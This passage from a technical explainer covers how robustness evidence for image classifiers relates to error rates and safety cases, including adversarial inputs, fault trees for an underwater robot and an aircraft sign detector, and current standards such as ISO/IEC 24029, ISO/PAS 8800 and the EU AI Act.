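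All of these comparisons use everyday images, and any weather effects are simulated. Taori and colleagues cite findings that chest X-ray classifiers are brittle when moved to another hospital, but they did not test whether robustness scores predict such failures. A labelled sample from the new hospital is better evidence, because even a correct ranking of classifiers by robustness would not give an error rate for any of them. With 1,000 random images, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that a classifier's true error rate there is at most 3.9 percentage points above the measured rate.

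### Inputs chosen by an attacker

λ is an average over inputs that arrive without regard to the classifier's mistakes. An attacker studies the classifier first and submits inputs because it gets them wrong. In the noise example, random changes cause an error in one copy out of 100. An attacker who knows the direction of the boundary causes an error every time, with a much smaller change.

An attacker can turn a rare error into a frequent one even without access to the network's internals. Suppose a classifier mislabels one in a million of the points in an image's neighbourhood. An attacker who tries N random points has a 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ᴺ chance of finding at least one that is mislabelled, or 63% after a million tries. If the classifier always gives the same input the same label, the attacker can then submit that point repeatedly and cause an error every time, even though the error probability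 under random noise is still one in a million.

An assessor could try to include attacks in the operational profile. If a share a of all inputs are attacks, each succeeds with probability s, and the error rate on other inputs is λ₀, then

λ = (1 − a)λ₀ + a × s

If λ₀ is 0.0001, one input in 1,000 is an attack and every attack succeeds, the error rate λ is 0.0011, eleven times as high as without attacks. The equation is correct, but past operation cannot establish the future attack rate a or success rate s. Attackers can send more inputs once they find a weakness, and s rises as their methods improve. A year without attacks provides no evidence about s, even if the classifier made no errors.

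Ford and colleagues add that a classifier that errs on randomly corrupted images is already insecure, because an attacker can submit such an image. An estimate of λ can therefore expose a security problem, but a low λ does not rule one out.

### Changes outside the tested neighbourhood

An attacker can also make changes that the robustness test did not include, most simply a larger change of the same kind. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a verifier for natural changes such as shear, which slants an image. For one classifier, it proved 76 of 100 correctly classified images robust to shear of size 0.1 within 20 minutes each. At size 0.2, it proved only four. Some of the other 96 may also be robust, since the verifier may have run out of time, but a proof at 0.1 does not show that an image is robust at 0.2.

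Even the ranking of classifiers can change with the radius. The study of 55 networks includes two versions of ResNet-152, one trained on attacks of up to 4/255 and the other on attacks of up to 16/255. At a test radius of 4/255, the first classified 46.7% of attacked images correctly and the second 41.0%, but at 8/255 the second did better. A security claim therefore needs evidence at the radius the attacker can reach.

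The distance measure excludes other changes. If a photograph has a black area next to a white one, shifting it sideways by one pixel turns some black pixels white, which is an L-infinity distance of 1. The shifted photograph looks the same to a person but lies far outside a neighbourhood with a radius of 8/255. A slight rotation has the same effect. A small sticker on a road sign may change a few pixels by nearly 1 and leave the rest unchanged, so a proof of robustness within 8/255 does not cover it either.

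Li and colleagues tested how well robustness to one kind of attack predicts robustness to another. Robustness at one radius predicted robustness at a larger radius, or under a related distance measure, with an r² above 0.7. For CIFAR-10 networks trained against L-infinity attacks, the r² between L-infinity robustness and robustness to an attack that shifts pixels slightly was close to zero. L-infinity robustness did correlate well with robustness to attacks that alter colours. An assessor therefore needs to test whether robustness to one kind of attack extends to another.

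The accuracy figures below show how much protection a network can lose. The first column gives accuracy under L-infinity attacks at 8/255. The second gives the average over two attacks with a larger radius or related distance, and the third gives the average over four attacks based on shifted pixels, colours or visual similarity.

| Training of the CIFAR-10 network | L-infinity attack | Related attacks | Other kinds of attack |
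|---|---|---|---|
| Against L-infinity attacks | 49.4% | 45.5% | 19.1% |
| Against shifted pixels | 0.1% | 3.4% | 9.5% |
| Against visually similar images, with an added penalty on variation | 29.4% | 33.6% | 55.0% |

The third network has the best score against other kinds of attack but a much lower one against the standard attack. It also labels only 72.5% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 83.4% for the first.

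### Claims that hold against an attacker

The guarantee from certified accuracy still holds if an attacker chooses each change within the radius, but not if the attacker also chooses the original images. At least 27.4% of the CNN-7 network's CIFAR-10 test images were either misclassified or had an adversarial example within 2/255. An attacker who can pick from five random images will have at least one such image about 80% of the time.

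Certificates for individual inputs are useful even under attack. Suppose the system runs a verifier on each image it receives and proves that the label stays the same within ε of that image. If an attacker changed the original by no more than ε, the original would have received the same label, so the change did not affect the answer, whichever original the attacker chose. The system can pass any image it cannot certify to a person.

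This check does not show that the label is correct, because the classifier may have been wrong about the original. An attacker who exceeds ε may produce an image with a stable but wrong label, or flood the system with images that fail the check. A claim based on such certificates should state the type and size of change permitted, and whether the attacker may choose the original image.

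## Robustness evidence in safety arguments and standards

A misclassification can cause harm only when a larger system acts on it, so regulators and engineers have to judge the safety of the whole vehicle or device. λ is one of many numbers they consider. A safety case connects these numbers in a written justification that the system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. British regulation requires a safety case for nuclear installations.

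### The structure of a safety case

Dong and colleagues write their safety case in a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. An argument breaks each claim into smaller claims until evidence can support them directly. Any assumption behind the argument becomes a side-claim, which needs its own support.

Their top claim, that the system is acceptably safe, is too vague to test, so they replace it with the claim that the system meets a list of safety requirements. This step needs a side-claim that the list is well defined, complete and strict enough. They then separate out the quantitative requirements and divide these among the components. They give the classifier a limit, P_req, and the assessor has to show with stated confidence that λ does not exceed it.

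Even a perfect estimate of λ therefore supports only one branch of the argument. If the list of requirements omits a hazard, the system may be unsafe even if every component stays within its limit.

### From the hazard study to the classifier

Dong and colleagues began with what their simulated underwater robot must do for a mission to succeed. It has to recognise every object it was sent to inspect, avoid collisions, keep a minimum distance from equipment and dock without help.

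The team then carried out a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. Experts apply guide words such as "too late", "no value" and "wrong value" to each part of a system to find out what could deviate from the design. Misclassification, for example, can cause a wrong value in the data that the object detector sends to the path planner, which could lead to erratic navigation, an unsafe distance, a collision or a failed inspection. The team listed three countermeasures: acoustic guidance, keeping the maximum safe distance when in doubt, and a minimum reliability for the classifier on critical objects. The third introduces a limit on λ into the safety case. Because countermeasures can create new requirements, the team repeats the study after adding them.

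One deviation can have several causes and several consequences, so the researchers next wrote separate chains of events. One chain leads from a misclassified object through three intermediate events to the loss of a safe distance. The chains join to form a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure. An OR gate in the tree means that any one of the events below it is enough to cause the event above, while an AND gate means that all of them have to happen.

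Engineers can calculate upwards from component failure rates to the risk of the top event, or downwards from a tolerable risk to limits for the components. Dong and colleagues review several principles for choosing the tolerable risk, such as the French railway rule that a new system must be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. For the robot, they favour the performance of human divers and remote operators as a benchmark, but they warn that data on it may be lacking, so they leave P_req without a value. Adversarial training lowered the estimated λ of the robot's detector, but without a value for P_req they cannot establish whether either version is good enough.

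### A worked fault tree

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that robots under human control come too close to equipment once in 1,000 missions, and that the engineers adopt this rate, 0.001, as the limit for the autonomous robot. The top event can happen in three ways, which an OR gate connects:

| Cause | Probability per mission |
|---|---|
| The thrusters or their controller fail | 0.0002 |
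| The robot misjudges its own position | 0.0003 |
| The classifier mislabels an object AND the sonar alarm fails to warn | at most 0.0005 |

The last figure is the limit minus the other two. Adding the probabilities under an OR gate slightly overstates the total, so the result is conservative.

The robot passes ten objects per mission, and the sonar alarm fails at 2% of them. If the two failures are independent, then

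10 × P_req × 0.02 = 0.0005

P_req = 0.0025

About 1,200 failure-free tests would support this limit with 95% confidence. Without the sonar, P_req would be 0.00005 and about 60,000 tests would be needed. Adding a second safeguard can reduce the amount of testing far more than any better estimate of λ.

The saving depends on the AND gate's assumption that the classifier and the sonar fail independently. But a thin cable may be hard to recognise in an image and also reflect little sound. If the sonar fails on 20% of the objects that the classifier mislabels, P_req falls to 0.00025 and the number of tests rises to about 12,000. Robustness tests of the classifier cannot detect this dependence, because they do not involve the sonar.

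### Errors that matter for safety

Many misclassifications cannot cause the top event. Suppose the robot keeps one metre away from pipes and three metres away from gas tanks. If it mistakes a gas tank for a pipe, it comes too close, but mistaking a pipe for a gas tank only wastes time. P_req limits the first kind of error, so a classifier with a λ of 0.01 would meet the limit of 0.0025 if no more than a quarter of its errors were dangerous.

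Each hazard has its own set of relevant errors and its own limit. For example, mistaking a pipe for a gas tank keeps the robot at a safe distance but may leave the pipe uninspected.

Dong and colleagues state that local robustness estimates should include only safety-related misclassifications, whereas an ordinary robustness test counts every change of label. Consider two images of gas tanks. Near the first, the classifier labels 2% of points "gas canister", which calls for the same three-metre distance. Near the second, it labels 0.5% of points "pipe". The first neighbourhood is less robust, but only the second contributes to the hazard. A developer could lower the misclassification rate λ from 0.010 to 0.006 while the rate of dangerous errors rises from 0.002 to 0.004.

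### The claims beneath the limit

Dong and colleagues divide object detection into four functions: classifying an object, locating it, doing both in time, and then tracking it. They develop the argument only for classification, so a complete safety case would need separate measures and limits for the other three.

They also define one input as the frame in which an object first appears in the camera's view, which makes it more plausible that successive inputs are independent.

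The claim about λ then rests on the four steps of the cell method, with the assumptions of each step as side-claims:

| Step | What the assessor has to justify |
|---|---|
| Divide the input space | The estimate of r is accurate, and each cell has a single correct label |
| Estimate the operational profile | The data represent future use, and the density estimate is accurate |
| Test the cells | The label is right, and inputs within a cell follow the assumed distribution |
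| Combine the results | The estimates are independent, and the tested cells represent the rest |

Setting out the argument like this lets a reviewer see where to object, though it does not make any of these claims true. In the two-dimensional running example, a reviewer could cite the much higher test error to reject the side-claim about labels, regardless of the calculated confidence level.

### A limit derived from an aircraft safety objective

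*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through the downward calculation to a numerical result. Its example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A neural network detects the sign in images from a forward-facing camera.

Fault trees in civil aviation normally give probabilities only to hardware failures. Engineers control software errors through a rigorous development process instead. Pai departs from this practice and gives the network's errors a probability, because the network's error rate for a given distribution of inputs is a probability. Dong and colleagues call this error rate λ.

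1. A missing warning counts as a minor failure, since the pilots are still watching for signs themselves. Aviation guidance allows such failures at most once in 1,000 flight hours.
2. A fault tree from an earlier study of the system gives missed signs a share of 0.0004 per flight. An aircraft meets two signs per flight on average, so Pai halves this to 0.0002.
3. The network examines 12 images during each approach, and the system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. The system therefore misses a sign if the network misses it in seven or more images.
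4. If each image has the same, independent probability p of a miss, the probability of missing the sign is

Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. For p = 0.1 the sum is 0.00005, a quarter of the permitted value. It reaches 0.0002 at p = 0.124. Pai accordingly requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 per image.

A network that misses one image in ten can thus form part of a system that misses one sign in 20,000, but only if the misses are independent. Suppose that low sun makes 1% of signs invisible to the network in all 12 images, and that the network misses 9.1% of the images of other signs. It still misses one image in ten on average, but the system now misses at least 1% of signs, 50 times the permitted share.

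Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent, but argues that the requirements remain valid because the binomial model is used only to specify them, not to verify them. The low-sun example shows that this defence fails for the per-image requirement on its own. It works for the full set of requirements, because Pai also requires the whole system to miss fewer than 0.02% of signs when tested on realistic, correlated images. This test is the demanding one, since passing it with 95% confidence takes about 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign.

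### Fragility as a fault in the specification

Pai's requirements do not yet cover robustness, but the paper proposes how to add it. In conventional aviation software, engineers treat a lack of robustness as an inadequacy in the requirements. Pai extends this view to neural networks. If a network fails on perturbed or abnormal inputs, the developers have not adequately defined its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work, or the distribution of inputs within that domain. The remedy is to include abnormal and extreme inputs in both definitions and to divide the tolerable error into two parts:

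total error = robustness-related error + all other error

Pai leaves measuring the first part to future work, but mentions the relative frequency of abnormal inputs that lead to failures as one possibility.

With invented numbers, a developer might divide the error limit of 0.124 into 0.03 for robustness and 0.094 for everything else. If 5% of images contain glare or water on the lens and the network misses the sign in half of them, the robustness-related error is 0.025. If it misses the sign in 8% of the remaining images, the other error is 0.076, so both are within their limits. If the share of images with glare or water doubles to 10%, the two errors become 0.05 and 0.072. The network then exceeds its robustness limit, but the total of 0.122 still meets the safety objective. Safety depends on the total error, though the division can help a developer decide what to improve.

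Pai's explanation fits glare well, because a careful description of an airport would include glare. It fits less well when a network changes its label after an alteration that nobody can see, because a developer could hardly have listed that alteration in advance and the failure seems to lie in the network. The disagreement over blame doesn't affect the estimate of λ, because a representative test set contains such inputs as often as they occur in use, but neither view accounts for inputs chosen by an attacker.

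### What each view asks an assessor to show

Pai calls the aircraft method top-down and the reliability model of Dong and colleagues bottom-up, because the model starts from a trained classifier and its data. "Bottom-up" fits their cell method but not their whole framework, which also works down from hazards to P_req. In practice, Dong and colleagues estimate λ for real networks but have no limit to compare it with, while Pai derives a limit but tests no network against it.

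| | Dong and colleagues | Pai |
|---|---|---|
| Result to show | An upper bound on λ below P_req | Miss rates per image and per sign below their limits |
| Use of altered inputs | Extra tests around each known input | Part of the test data, if they can occur in use |
| Hardest point to justify | Labels and noise inside each neighbourhood | How often abnormal inputs occur |
| Still missing | A value for P_req; three of the four detector functions | The robustness share; false alarms |

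An assessor following Pai does not need neighbourhood tests to check the per-image limit. Pai calculates that with 26,393 independent images, the measured error would be within 0.012 of the true error with a probability of at least 0.999. Neighbourhood tests are more useful when the limit is so low that there are too few labelled inputs to check it directly, but the assessor then has to justify every side-claim of the cell method.

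### Current standards and guidance

The most detailed standards are the ISO/IEC 24029 series. Its second part, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), covers formal methods and is listed as current by BSI, the British standards body. To prove that a network handles noisy inputs, a developer has to state a stability property, for example that a photograph of a car keeps its label under any rotation of up to five degrees. According to the standard, such guarantees apply only to the tested sample. The standard also cites a quality model that classes robustness as a sub-characteristic of reliability. This classification is a matter of terminology and provides no way to calculate one from the other.

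The third part, on statistical methods, was still a draft in the February 2026 edition listed by the German standards body. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025) requires developers to specify the expected disturbances, set thresholds and justify them. They must test each part of the intended domain against its threshold, using representative data, and measure how far performance drops under each disturbance and under meaningful combinations. During operation, they must repeat the assessment regularly on data from actual use. The life-cycle requirements do not oblige anyone to derive the thresholds from a system's safety target.

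The draft uses "robustness" more broadly than research on neighbourhoods does. One of its examples is a speech recogniser designed for equal numbers of men and women but used by a group that is 80% men. If the error rate were 2% for men and 6% for women, the overall rate would fall from 4% to 2.8%, even though no individual recording had changed. The draft treats this as a robustness concern, but in reliability terms it is a change of operational profile. Two reports of "robustness" under the same standard may therefore describe very different evidence.

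The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second edition of its AI concept paper in March 2024. The paper sets separate objectives for a trained model's stability across its operational design domain and for its robustness in adverse conditions. According to Pai, the guidance proposes to relate safety objectives to model performance but does not clarify how to derive valid performance requirements from those objectives.

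ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for road vehicles, describes how to derive requirements for an AI component from the vehicle's safety requirements, and what evidence an assurance argument needs. Manufacturers still have to choose the measures and limits for each application.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, take measures against adversarial examples. The article sets no perturbation radius or maximum error rate. The Act's article on risk management requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider defines in advance. These provisions largely do not apply to cars and aircraft, because the EU regulates them under separate laws.

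The EU has postponed these duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

| Text | Local property | Error rate | Link from one to the other |
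|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029, part 2 | Yes | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 24029, part 3 (draft) | Possible, among other measures | Performance under disturbance, with thresholds the developer sets | No required method |
| EASA concept paper | Stability and robustness of the model | Performance on test data | No required method |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Possible as evidence | Possible as a requirement | From vehicle safety to component requirements, not from local robustness to λ |
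| AI Act, Article 15 | No specific property | Declared accuracy, with no fixed limit | No |
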